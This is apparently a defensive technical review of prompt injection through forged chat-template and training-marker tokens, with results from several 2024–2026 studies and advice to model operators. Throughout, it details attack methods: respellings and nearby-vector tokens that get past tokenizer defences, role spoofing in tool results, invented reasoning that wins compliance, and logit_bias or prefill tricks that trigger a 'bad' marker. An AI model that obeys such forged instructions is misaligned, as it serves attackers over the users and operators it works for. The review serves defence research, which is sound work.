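| Seed-OSS-36B, direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
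| Seed-OSS-36B, data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |

Every gap except the one for data stealing on Qwen3-8B was significant in every run. Matched was always within 1.7 points of Reserved, so the extra tokens barely weakened the attack. The result also held with other samples of cases and with a second inference engine. Placing the extra tokens right after a marker made a noticeable difference only on Llama-3.1, where the direct-harm gap was still 44.1 points.

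On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, injections with template markers split into subwords succeeded less often than plain injections without markers. But splitting the markers did not eliminate the attack on any model. Direct-harm attacks with split markers still succeeded on 11.1% of cases for GLM-4.5 and 39.7% for Llama-3.1, and attackers can recover much of the lost success rate by searching for other spellings.

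InjecAgent checks only the agent's next tool call, while AgentDojo runs the whole task. On 409 AgentDojo pairs of a user task and an injected task, the identity gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. Forged blocks succeed less often on AgentDojo even without the barrier, so it has fewer successful attacks to prevent. In a second set of 224 pairs, the attack success rate fell from 30.2% under Matched to 4.7% under Split on Qwen3-8B's travel tasks, and from 19.1% to 6.7% on Llama-3.1's banking tasks. The gap was positive in all ten combinations of model and task area, and in six of them it was significant in every run.

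### Why Qwen3-8B gave up so little

Qwen3-8B seems to respond to the spelling of its own markers even when they are split into pieces. When Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each split marker, which left the length and the number of tokens unchanged, attack success on Qwen3-8B fell by a further 39.1 points. The same edit changed the other models' rates by less than 10 points in either direction.

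The gap also depends on the forged block. On Qwen3-8B, a block that opened a system turn and then began the assistant's reply with "Understood. I will do that now" gave a gap of 18.8 points. A block that forged an assistant message reporting that the tool had worked, followed by a new user request, gave no gap, because about 94% of attacks succeeded however the markers arrived. On Llama-3.1, the gap stayed between 54 and 62 points with all three blocks. The figure of 8.1 therefore describes Qwen3-8B under one particular attack, and another attack could make the barrier look more or less useful.

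Qwen3-8B writes out a block of reasoning before it acts, and the split attack worked through that reasoning. When the researchers suppressed it, the direct-harm gap between Split and the versions with reserved ids widened from 8.1 to 49.8 points. Success under Split fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the versions with reserved ids did slightly better. Most of the change came from replies that called no tool. Their share under Split rose from 25% to 64% in a run that compared the model with and without reasoning.

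The model apparently acts on a reserved id without reasoning, but needs reasoning to infer from the text that a split marker is meant to start a new turn. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern less strongly, with the gap between the two attacks growing from 17.6 to 34.7 points when reasoning was off. The gap hardly changed on GLM-4.5, but only because the split attack already succeeded just 12% of the time. Operators of reasoning models can therefore expect less benefit from blocking the ids. They still need to block them if they turn reasoning off, since attacks with reserved ids worked at least as well on Qwen3-8B without reasoning.

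### The study that found no effect

Earlier in 2026, Deng, Xiao and colleagues compared the two encodings on Qwen3-8B in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* and reached the opposite conclusion. They wanted to know why the forged templates found by their search program worked, so they selected cases in which their attack succeeded and a plain injection failed, then measured the probability that the model would produce the attacker's tool call. Splitting each role marker into single characters lowered that probability only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Replacing the markers' angle brackets with HTML codes lowered it to 46.29%, and removing the brackets lowered it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on tag-shaped text, not on particular special tokens. If they were right, re-encoding markers as subwords would be nearly useless.

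Zhan and colleagues also split the markers on Qwen3-8B into single characters, and attack success fell by 54.2 points compared with a control of the same length. To explain the disagreement, they rebuilt the earlier measure on their own data. They made the model begin a tool call and measured the probability it gave to the attacker's tool among the available tools. On Qwen3-8B, that probability fell from 99.998% to 99.860%, much like the earlier result. On Llama-3.1, it fell from 95.52% to 55.72%.

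The Qwen3-8B measure started above 99% in every selected case, so a weakened attack could leave it almost unchanged. The rebuilt measure may also hide some of the effect because it makes the model start a tool call and therefore can't count cases where a split marker leads the model to make no call at all. Applying the same case selection to the newer data raised the direct-harm gap on Qwen3-8B from 8.1 to 12.8 points, so the selection was not the cause.

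This explanation relies on a reconstruction, and Deng and colleagues used an optimised template while the later study used a fixed one. But when Deng and colleagues split the markers, the attention weight they measured on the attack text fell from 10.82 to 6.22, which hints that something had changed. This weight indicates how heavily the model drew on the attack text when producing its next token.

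Splitting markers into single characters lowered attack success on Qwen3-8B by 46.6 points more than splitting them into ordinary subwords did. On Llama-3.1, however, the attack succeeded 11.4 points more often with single characters than with subwords, so operators should test the single-character split on their own model before adopting it.

### One vector at the marker's position

A reserved id only selects a row in the embedding table. To test whether the effect comes from that row, Zhan and colleagues left the token sequence unchanged and replaced only the input vector at each forged marker. They tried three replacements: the average of the vectors for the marker's subwords, the vector of the ordinary token closest to the marker in the table, and the vector of a different reserved token. The success rates below are for all 510 direct-harm cases in the benchmark.

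| Input at the marker positions | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own vector | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| Average of its subwords' vectors | 76.9% | 58.4% |
| Vector of the nearest ordinary token | 78.2% | 98.4% |
| Vector of another reserved token | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| For comparison, the marker split into subwords | 78.2% | 39.8% |

The Llama-3.1 column is more informative because splitting the marker into subwords weakened the attack so much there. Averaging the subwords recovered only part of the attack's effectiveness. Using the nearest ordinary token recovered all of it, and an attacker can type that token to get around the barrier.

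The most surprising result came from the last replacement, which was the end-of-document token on Qwen3-8B and a token that marks calls to built-in tools on Llama-3.1. Neither token opens a turn in a conversation, yet both worked about as well as the real marker. The models may have learned only that a control token in that position starts a new section, although two tokens on two models are thin evidence for that. If so, a forged training marker might act as a fake turn boundary in addition to triggering the behaviour it labels. That possibility gives operators a reason to block every reserved id, including those whose purpose seems harmless.

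### What instruction tuning adds

A model could get this preference from pretraining or from instruction tuning, the later training that makes it into an assistant. Zhan and colleagues compared three models with their base versions, which had not been instruction-tuned. Base models don't stop at the end of a turn, so the researchers couldn't count successful tool calls. Instead, they made each model begin a tool call and compared the raw scores (logits) it gave to the attacker's tool and the user's tool. The identity gap here is how much more the scores favour the attacker's tool under Matched than under Split.

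The logit gap rose from 0.15 in the base model to 7.82 after tuning for Qwen3-1.7B, from −0.46 to 0.68 for Qwen3-8B, and from −2.60 to 0.33 for Seed-OSS-36B. At 7.82, the reserved ids multiplied the odds of the attacker's tool over the user's by e^7.82, or about 2,500. A gap of 0.33 multiplies them by only 1.4, which seems too little to account for the 58.6-point difference in Seed-OSS-36B's real tool calls. Starting the tool call for the model probably hides much of the effect, as in the reconstruction of the earlier study.

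All three pairs moved in the same direction, and no base model preferred the reserved marker to a meaningful degree. The researchers suggest that because chat training puts reserved markers only where a turn really begins or ends, a model can learn to treat the marker's vector as a reliable sign of a boundary, and so respond to a forged marker as if it were real. The comparison is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out others. A direct test would train one model on markers only in genuine positions and another on markers that also appear in false ones, but nobody has reported such a test.

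### What this predicts for a training marker

Like a chat token, a training marker can appear in training only where it belongs, and it can appear far more often. Korbak and colleagues placed a good or bad token before nearly every sentence of pretraining, and Maini and colleagues put their tag only into text that a classifier had flagged as unsafe. If a token's authority comes from appearing only where it belongs, the vector of a marker seen throughout pretraining should be strongly tied to its behaviour. The marker's spelling in ordinary subwords would rarely have appeared in the corpus, so it should have much less effect. The identity gap should therefore be large, at least straight after pretraining. This is an inference from chat tokens, and no published experiment has measured the gap for a marker of this kind.

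A formula from *Steerable by Design* (2026), a paper on conditional pretraining, helps to show what blocking the id would leave. If f is the kind of text, such as Wikipedia or Reddit, a model that receives no label has to guess it from the context:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context)

where the sum runs over the possible kinds. Whoever writes the context can influence the last factor, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit may be enough to tip the model towards it. Applied to good and bad text, a forged bad marker would push p(bad | context) close to 1 in a single token. The same characters as subwords could only shift it in the way that any other words do.

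The paper's remedy sends the label through a separate encoder, so the text can't set it directly. During generation, though, the model predicts the label from the text so far, so a user's words could presumably still influence it unless the operator sets the label.

The gap could also be smaller than predicted, because a marker's name may mean something in plain English. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, starting a text with Wikipedia's address made the output less toxic even in a model trained without such labels, although the effect was stronger in the model trained with them. The name of the safety tag, "potentially unsafe content", is just as readable, and a model that reasons could infer the tag's meaning from it, as Qwen3-8B did with its chat markers. Later chat training may also weaken the marker's effect.

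Two experiments have come close to measuring how much blocking the reserved token achieves. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) used a reserved token to mark hazardous sentences in biology texts during extra pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model to answer hazardous questions when the token stood directly before the answer, and to refuse the same questions without it. The finished 14-billion-parameter model refused 86.3% of hazardous questions without the token. When a user typed the token into the question, the model refused 88.8% if the token was encoded as a single id and 97.3% if it was split into five subwords.

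Typing the marker did not unlock the answers, and the model was most cautious when the marker was split into pieces. But in training the token came immediately before the answer, and here it came earlier, inside the question. The result is good evidence that the marker fails inside the question, but it leaves largely open whether the marker would work immediately before the answer. A user who could also forge the markers that end the user's turn and start the assistant's could probably put the token there. If so, blocking forged chat markers also helps protect the training marker.

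The other experiment has come closest so far to creating a reserved token for AI misbehaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new "quarantine" token to a 120-billion-parameter model and trained the model on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. The documents described AI systems that misbehave in the token's context and behave well elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model to give risky advice, using a system prompt that placed the model in that context.

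Without the token in the prompt, the finished model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not trained on the documents. But telling it in ordinary words, still without the token, that it was "in quarantine mode" raised the rate to 51%, and "simulation mode" raised it to 43%. The same prompts had no effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice, so the model probably learned to associate the behaviour with the sentence around the token as well as with the token. For a marker introduced in this way, users would still be able to trigger much of the behaviour even if they couldn't enter the token's id. Conditional training in the style of Korbak and colleagues puts no such sentence around its markers, so blocking the token may work better there.

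### The same test on a behaviour marker

A developer with access to the token ids could run the experiment on a marker for bad text. In place of attack success, the measure would be H, the share of sampled continuations that a classifier rates as showing the marked behaviour. The gap would be

Δ = H(Matched) − H(Split)

on the same set of harmless opening sentences, with the marker where training put it. For the markers of Korbak and colleagues that means directly before the text to be generated. For the tag of Maini and colleagues it means scattered through the opening at the training rate of one position in twenty.

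The test needs three controls: a version with no marker, to show how often the behaviour appears anyway; a version in plain words, such as "The following text is toxic"; and a version with an unrelated reserved token in the marker's place. Since another reserved token's vector could stand in for a chat marker, the developer has to know whether the bad marker triggers its own behaviour or whether any control token disturbs the model in the same way.

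If the opening sentences are so vile that the model continues badly every time, H starts near 100% and the measurement can't show a difference between versions. This problem spoiled the earlier Qwen3-8B measurement. The developer should also let the model write freely and score the whole output, since the probability of one chosen token can miss a change in what the model would write.

Running the whole experiment after pretraining and again after chat training would show whether the marker's effect fades. If the Split rate in the released model equals the rate with no marker, encoding user text as subwords has removed any effect of typing the marker. If the Split rate stays well above it, the spelling itself triggers the behaviour, and the developer would do better to give the marker a meaningless name, or no spelling at all, before training the next model.

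## Dealing with imitations that need no reserved token

Users may be able to get a marker's effect with ordinary tokens, even if the marker has a meaningless name or no spelling, which leaves them nothing to copy. A passage can resemble a marked passage so closely that the model infers the marker, or an ordinary token can have an input vector near the marker's. Even a perfect encoder lets such text through because it contains no reserved id.

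### Respellings that get past the encoder

Zhan and colleagues tested their tokenizer defence against an attacker who knows about it and respells the forged markers. They tried 115 to 133 candidate respellings per model, including those from six simple rules fixed in advance. They chose the best candidate on one set of cases and measured it on another, so luck in choosing did not inflate the result. After encoding, no candidate contained a reserved id.

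The table gives the attacker's best success rate on the direct-harm cases.

| Model | No defence | Defence, best of six rules | Defence, best respelling found | Points removed against the best respelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% | 5.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% | 1.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% | 12.2 |

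The defence lowered the attacker's best success rate by up to 51.8 points against the six rules, but by at most 12.2 points against the best respelling. It did not lower the best respelling's success rate at all on Qwen3-8B's data-stealing cases.

On every model except Qwen3-8B, the best respelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose input vector lies near the marker's. This agrees with the results of the earlier vector swaps on Llama-3.1. Zhu and colleagues had used the same weakness to get past filters. These ordinary tokens don't have to look like markers, so a filter that searches for marker-like text can miss them.

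Whether looking like a real marker helps the attack depends on the model. On Qwen3-8B, attacks succeeded 20.4% of the time with plain-word labels, 39.6% with invented markers shaped like the real ones, and 74.7% with the real markers split into subwords. On Llama-3.1, the rates for the same three imitations fell from 52.0% to 46.1% to 40.2%. Deleting everything that looks like a marker would therefore weaken the attack on Qwen3-8B but might slightly strengthen it on Llama-3.1.

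The encoder is still worth using, because on three of the four models it defeats most attacks copied from a published template. It also forces an attacker to search each model separately for tokens with nearby vectors, which is much easier with the model's weights. But an operator should expect a determined attacker to recover most of the effectiveness that the encoder takes away.

### Forged turns against commercial models

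Zhan and colleagues studied open-weight models. In October 2026, Ezra Edelman, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues tested commercial models in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. Role spoofing means impersonating the user inside text from another source, such as a tool result. The researchers combined forged markers, which always reached the model as ordinary text, with content phrased like a real user's request.

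The researchers wanted to measure whether a model treats a forged user message like a real one, separately from whether it will do harm. On AgentDojo's workspace tasks, they first measured how often each model carried out the attacker's task when the real user asked for it. They then hid the same task in a tool result, measured how often the model carried it out, and divided that rate by the first. They also built a testbed of 24 tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. They drew both the user's and the attacker's tasks from the same pool, so the attacker's requests were no stranger than the user's.

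| Model | AgentDojo, user asked | AgentDojo, forged message asked | Ratio | Success in the small testbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% | 72.5% |
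| Gemini 3.5 Flash | not reported | not reported | not reported | 98.5% |

The ratio above 100% for Opus 5 is within the margin of error, so it does not show that the model follows forged messages more often than genuine ones. A high ratio also does not imply a high absolute rate, since Opus 5 carried out fewer than a third of the attacker's tasks regardless of who asked.

These AgentDojo runs favored the attacker because they inserted the text into tool results unchanged. AgentDojo normally writes results in YAML, a format that escapes some characters. With YAML, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4, at a ratio of 86.6%, but not on Opus 5. With JSON, another common format, and an attack adapted to it, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. An operator therefore can't rely on the format of tool results to stop role spoofing.

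### Structure cues and content cues

The encoder keeps reserved ids out of outside text, so a model can identify who wrote a message by finding the last real message boundary and reading the role after it. Edelman and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do this. They argue that models learn less reliable rules instead because those rules also work on ordinary training conversations.

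One such rule uses content. Short instructions usually come from users, and structured data usually comes from tools. Another uses structure, but accepts anything that looks like the start of a message. In the researchers' two-layer construction, the model's judgement of the role depends on a score

z = (1 − w)·C + w·r

which means "user" when positive and "tool" when negative. C is an average over nearby words of log[P(word | user) / P(word | tool)], so it measures whether the text sounds like a user. The value r is +1 if the role word the model finds is "user" and −1 if it is "tool". The weight w sets how much the model relies on structure instead of content.

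Another setting, η, controls how much a forged message start counts when the model looks for the role word. At η = 0 only real starts count, and at η = 1 forged starts count as much as real ones. Every value of η gives exactly the same output in a conversation with no forged starts, so the model can't learn η = 0 from ordinary chat training.

An attack that forges both cues defeats the content rule and the loose structure rule. To see which cue real models use, Edelman and colleagues showed them conversations and asked whether a given snippet came from a tool. Some conversations had misleading content and no forged markers, and others had forged markers around random web text. Forged markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was more often fooled by content. The results depended on the wording of the question, so they are weak evidence for ranking the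 models.

An imitation can work through its content alone, without any marker. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took harmful requests and added invented reasoning written in the style of the target model's own. Six OpenAI models complied with about 60% of these requests on average, compared with at most 4% under standard tests. When another model rephrased the same argument without that style, the rate fell to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%), which suggests that the models accepted the text as their own conclusions without checking it.

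### Why the two papers weigh the reserved id differently

Zhan and colleagues found that removing the reserved id reduced attack success by 39 to 66 points on three model families. Edelman and colleagues found that attacks without the id were nearly as effective as real user requests, and they say current models are still vulnerable when the attack is "implemented correctly". The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things.

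Edelman and colleagues never sent a reserved id, so we can't tell from their results how much one would have added. Zhan and colleagues sent the same text with and without one. The two groups also measured success differently. Zhan and colleagues measured how often, across all cases, the agent called the attacker's tool. Edelman and colleagues compared each model's response with its response to a real user, so a success rate of 29.7% against Opus 5 counts as complete impersonation by their measure.

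The attacks differed too. Zhan and colleagues used one short forged block per model family, usually a system turn, while Edelman and colleagues wrote a longer fictional exchange in which both the markers and the wording suggested a real user. The models may also matter, because attacks on Qwen3-8B without the reserved id depended heavily on the model's reasoning, and newer commercial models may be better at inferring a new turn from text alone. This is an inference, and testing it would require a provider to send reserved ids to its own models.

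Zhan and colleagues' respelling test supports the same conclusion as the results on commercial models. A reserved id is a ready-made source of authority, but an attacker without one can often find a substitute.

### Training on attacks

Edelman and colleagues used a tiny transformer and invented conversations to study what adversarial training teaches a model. The words in user and tool messages came from different distributions, so the model could identify a message's role from its content or its structure.

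After pretraining and instruction tuning, the model resisted forged structure but not misleading content. The researchers then trained it on messages with misleading content, paired with the correct responses. It learned to resist those messages but became vulnerable to forged structure. An attack that combined both remained almost as effective as before. Training had shifted the model's reliance from content to structure, but the data had not taught it to distinguish real markers from forged ones.

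Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, showed a similar pattern after one copy was fine-tuned on misleading content and another on forged markers. The table shows how often each copy correctly identified a snippet's source. None of the test attacks appeared in training.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Trained on misleading content | Trained on forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
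| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training on one type of attack worked very well against new attacks of that type and hardly at all against the other type. The obvious next step is to train one model on both, which this experiment didn't do. The researchers accept that future models may solve role spoofing this way, but doubt that adding more cases guarantees that a model learns a reliable rule.

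An attacker with the model's weights can go beyond these two types and optimise an attack against the model. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) did this to StruQ and SecAlign, two similar defences that rely on fine-tuning. Their attacks succeeded in up to 70% of cases with a modest increase in length.

Ye and colleagues add that training on attacks has a drawback even when it works. If a model learns to discount text that resembles its own reasoning but cannot identify where the text came from, it must also discount its real reasoning.

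### Reading the role the model has inferred

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Ye and colleagues built probes that predict which role the model assigns to each token. They placed the same passages of web text inside the markers for each of five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). Because the words were identical across roles, the probes had to learn the effect of the markers.

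Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to real user messages placed inside tool markers. Across four open models, the probes gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest "user" scores to 70% in the group with the highest. The researchers left open whether such probes could detect attacks.

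Edelman and colleagues turned the idea into a detector. The serving software always has a record of each message's real role, so it can raise an alarm when the model infers a different one. Their first attempt asked the model who had sent the text. This caught every attack until attackers added instructions for how to answer that question. Detection then fell to 0% on Gemma 4 31B and 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

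Probes were harder to mislead. The researchers trained them on artificial conversations filled with random tokens, without any attacks. They scored each tool result by its most suspicious token, so an attacker can't hide a forged message by surrounding it with harmless text. On both models, the probes caught more than 99% of attacks they had not seen, with no false alarms. They also did better than probes trained on realistic attacks.

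The probes raised no false alarms in 2,156 clean runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to roughly one in 700, and that could still be a nuisance for a busy agent. The researchers left out attacks that never fooled the model in eight tries, and they did not test an attacker who searched for text with a low probe score. The probes detect only impersonation, so they can miss an injected instruction that the model follows while still recognising it as tool output. Only someone with access to the model's activations can use them.

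How well a probe works depends heavily on its training recipe. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes an exploratory detector based on the earlier probes, which was trained on single messages and averaged the scores of up to 16 tokens. It scored between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Edelman and colleagues also tried more than 100 versions of the earlier recipe on each model, and even the best did worse than their own probes.

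### Marking every token as instruction or data

Chat markers show the role only at the edges of a message, so the model has to keep track of it for all the text in between. Another defence encodes the role in every token's input vector. The attacker can't choose this encoding, because the serving software sets it according to where the text came from.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, added a learned vector for each role:

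input vector = E(token) + S(role)

E is the ordinary embedding table. S, which was trained during instruction tuning, has one row each for system instructions, user instructions, outside data and model output. The share of attacks that models resisted rose by an average of up to 15.75 points on one benchmark and 18.68 on another. According to Edelman and colleagues, this work did not test forged special tokens.

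*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed rotation instead. It takes the numbers in each data token's input vector two at a time and replaces each pair (a, b) with (−b, a). Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors. The rotation adds no learned parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to use it.

The researchers fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instruction data with no attacks. Compared with models that had only special delimiter tokens and an explanatory prompt, average attack success on four tests of injected instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. When the researchers left the vectors for injected instructions unrotated, the model obeyed those instructions nearly twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself caused the improvement.

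The gains varied by model and test. On the third test, attack success fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen 3 8B but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B. For attacks typed by the user, average attack success fell by 8.6 and 9.4 points on two tests, by 2.7 points on another and not at all on a fourth. The learned role vectors of Wu and colleagues gave almost no average improvement in the same experiments, although they had helped in the original ones. Zverev and colleagues found that the role information these vectors add was easy to read in the first layers but faded to about the ordinary level in later layers. They tested only single exchanges and left longer conversations to future work.

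### What carries over to a marker for bad text

These experiments concern roles, so applying them to a training marker is an inference. Content cues probably matter even more with a marker, since a few abusive sentences may push a conditionally trained model towards the marked behaviour even when the marker is absent. The toy experiment suggests another risk, that training a model to stay polite after abusive text could make it rely more on the marker and on anything with a similar input vector.

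A developer could train a probe for the marker on the same random text placed after the good marker and after the bad one. No user message should legitimately follow the bad marker, so the probe's correct output would always be known. But honest users sometimes submit vile text, for example when a moderator asks whether a comment breaks the rules. The model may correctly represent that text as bad, and the probe would raise a false alarm. Running the probe on the model's own replies should reduce this problem, though a reply that quotes the comment might still trigger it.

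The rotation would protect against a marker hidden in a web page or a file. If the reserved id slipped through in such data, the rotation would turn its vector at right angles to the one the model learned in pretraining. The operator decides which text counts as data, so protection against a chat user who types an imitation depends on the application. A translation tool could rotate everything the user submits. A general chatbot has to follow the user's requests, so it would probably leave them unrotated, including any imitation they contain. Separate vectors for each role, as in the design of Wu and colleagues, could distinguish the user's text from the operator's. Neither team tested their method on a training marker.

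A developer might also choose a marker whose vector has no close neighbours among ordinary tokens. Neither Zhan and colleagues nor Edelman and colleagues tested this, since both worked with models that already had chat markers. But Zhan and colleagues did compare Qwen3-8B's turn marker with all 151,643 ordinary tokens using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The marker effectively had no close neighbour, since the highest similarity was 0.070, about the maximum expected from that many random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions.

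On Qwen3-8B, replacing the marker's vector with the closest ordinary one worked no better than splitting the marker into subwords. The best respelling was a lightly altered copy of the marker's text. This fits the idea that an isolated marker vector blocks attacks that substitute a nearby ordinary token. Qwen3-8B was still easy to attack because it responds strongly to the text of its markers.

A marker's vector changes during training, so the developer would need to measure its neighbours in the finished model. The vector's starting point may also matter, since the reserved tokens in StruQ began as copies of ordinary tokens' vectors and so had close neighbours from the start. Checking only the nearest token would not be enough, because on the three models where neighbours worked best, the most effective one was not the nearest. The developer could try several neighbours in the marker's place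 and measure how often the marked behaviour appears. If one of them triggers it, blocking that token would be a poor fix, because honest users need it as part of the ordinary vocabulary.

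## Deciding on raw completion access and open weights

The operator blocks reserved tokens in user input when calling the tokenizer, so the protection holds only while the operator makes that call. In a chat window, the operator always makes it. But some customers want to write the first words of the model's answer or send a prompt without a chat template, and others download the model and run it on their own machines. Each of these arrangements gives the caller some of the work that the operator's software was doing, which removes part of the protection.

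### What each level of access leaves in place

Suppose the software around a conditionally trained model encodes outside text without the special-token matcher, inserts its own markers as ids, searches the finished prompt for the id of the bad marker @bad@, and gives that marker zero probability in the output. The table shows how much of this protection remains as the caller gains control. The entries are inferences from the point at which each protection acts, and no published test covers them all.

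| Access level | What the caller controls | What still protects the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | The text of messages | Everything |
| Chat with a prefilled reply | Also the opening of the model's answer | Everything, if the server encodes the opening as untrusted text |
| Chat with adjustable token probabilities | Also how likely each token is in the output | Everything, if the server's own block on the marker is absolute |
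| Completion from strings | All the text of the prompt | Encoding, id search and output block, but no chat template |
| Completion from token ids | The exact sequence of ids | Id search and output block |
| Completion from input vectors | The numbers the model starts from | Output block |
| Customer fine-tuning | Part of what the model learns | Everything, for the marker itself, but the behaviour may gain another trigger |
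| Full weights | Everything | Nothing |

### Prefilled replies

With a prefilled reply, the caller writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended this in 2025 for skipping preambles, forcing the output into a data format such as JSON, and keeping the model in character during role-play. Jiang and colleagues used the same technique to jailbreak Llama-3, and a caller who is allowed to prefill can use it without forging an assistant turn.

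Prefilling matters even more for a training marker because it puts text directly before the model's answer. When Lee, Han and Yun typed their hazard token into a question, the model still refused, but training had always placed that token directly before the answer. If the server encodes the prefill with the special-token matcher on, a prefill of just @bad@ puts the reserved id in the position where conditional training trained the model to follow it.

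Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature, starting with its 4.6 models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1 also returns an error when a request contains a prefilled reply. The guide tells developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead.

Open-source engines, by contrast, support prefilling. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* documents a setting, continue_final_message, that leaves the last message open so that the model continues it. The developer ServeurpersoCom (2026), in *server, webui*, added the same setting to llama.cpp's server in May 2026 to match vLLM. An operator who offers prefilling should treat the prefilled text as untrusted, even though it sits in the assistant's turn. vLLM passes typed markers in user messages and tool results to the model as reserved ids, and it probably does the same with a prefilled reply, since the chat template combines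 every message into one string.

vLLM's chat requests have two other fields that deserve attention. One holds a chat template supplied by the caller. If the server uses it, the caller is writing the part of the prompt that a source-aware encoder trusts, so the operator should refuse the field or check that the installed version ignores it. The other asks the server to return token ids along with the answer, including those of the prompt. That is convenient for an operator running the reachability test, but on a public service it would show any customer the id of the good marker that the template inserts, and the bad marker probably has the id next to it.

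### Adjusting token probabilities

A caller may be able to make the model produce the marker itself. The setting logit_bias, which vLLM accepts, adds a number b to a token's raw score at every step. A token with probability p then has probability

p′ = p·eᵇ / (1 − p + p·eᵇ)

If a marker has a one-in-a-million chance of being the next token, a bias of 10 raises that to about 2.2%. The marker would then appear roughly once in 46 tokens, and the model would continue from it each time. A bias of 20 would be useless to an attacker because nearly every token would be the marker. A model trained as Korbak and colleagues trained theirs would be much easier to attack. Its training data had a marker before nearly every sentence, so a marker is already likely whenever a sentence ends.

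A caller cannot use a positive bias to make the model produce a marker that is blocked completely. The software blocks the marker by setting its raw score to minus infinity, which gives it zero probability, and adding a finite number to minus infinity changes nothing. A large negative bias is less safe, because the caller may be able to cancel it with a positive one.

vLLM also accepts a list of allowed token ids and limits the output to them. A caller could allow every ordinary token and the bad marker while leaving out the good marker, so that the model has only one marker to choose wherever it expects to write one. The returned text might show nothing odd, since vLLM omits special tokens from it by default, and the customer would see only the bad text that followed.

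According to OpenVINO's *OpenAI API completions endpoint*, Intel's model server doesn't support logit_bias on its completions endpoint. An operator whose engine does support it can strip the field from requests before they reach the engine. Few customers would miss it, though some use it for legitimate purposes such as banning a word.

### Completion from text

With completion from strings, the caller writes the entire prompt. The operator can still encode that string without the matcher, which stops the caller from producing any reserved id. But people who ask for this access often want to write the chat markers themselves, for instance to test their own template. An operator can allow the chat markers and withhold the training markers, for example by listing only the chat tokens in tiktoken's allowed_special setting.

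The good marker is the harder problem. In a chat service, the template places it before every reply. A raw completion has no template, so the model starts without the label that conditional training relies on and draws on a mixture of good and bad text, even if the caller has never heard of @bad@. The server can put the good marker's id at the front of every prompt, but a model that learned a separate label for each sentence may give little weight to one that is thousands of tokens back. The prompts that Korbak and colleagues tested always began with the good marker and were short enough for it to have an effect.

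Hosted completion access has been shrinking for reasons unrelated to markers. In 2023, OpenAI labelled its Completions API "legacy" in *GPT-4 API general availability* and said it did not plan to release new models on it publicly. The third-party guide *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for three older models, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice*, posted on its forum, schedules the shutdown of customers' fine-tuned versions of babbage-002 and davinci-002 for 23 October. Under OpenAI's definitions, a model that has been shut down no longer accepts requests through the standard API.

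### Token ids and input vectors

Completion access is now easiest to find in self-hosted engines. vLLM's completion requests accept a string, a list of token ids, or a batch of either as the prompt. The request format includes checks for problems such as an empty prompt or conflicting settings, but no check on which ids the caller sent. The experiments in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* depended on this. Zhan and colleagues sent vLLM prompts as lists of ids, including the reserved ids for forged markers, and the models acted on them.

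A caller who sends token ids skips the tokenizer, so no choice of encoder can help. Searching the finished prompt for @bad@ still works, because the token has one known id and customers have no reason to send it. The operator has to run that search on the server, after any software the caller controls.

Operators can't switch off token-id input, because a source-aware encoder needs an engine that accepts ids. The sensible arrangement is to keep the engine on a private network, where only the operator's own front-end can send it ids, and to give customers a text interface.

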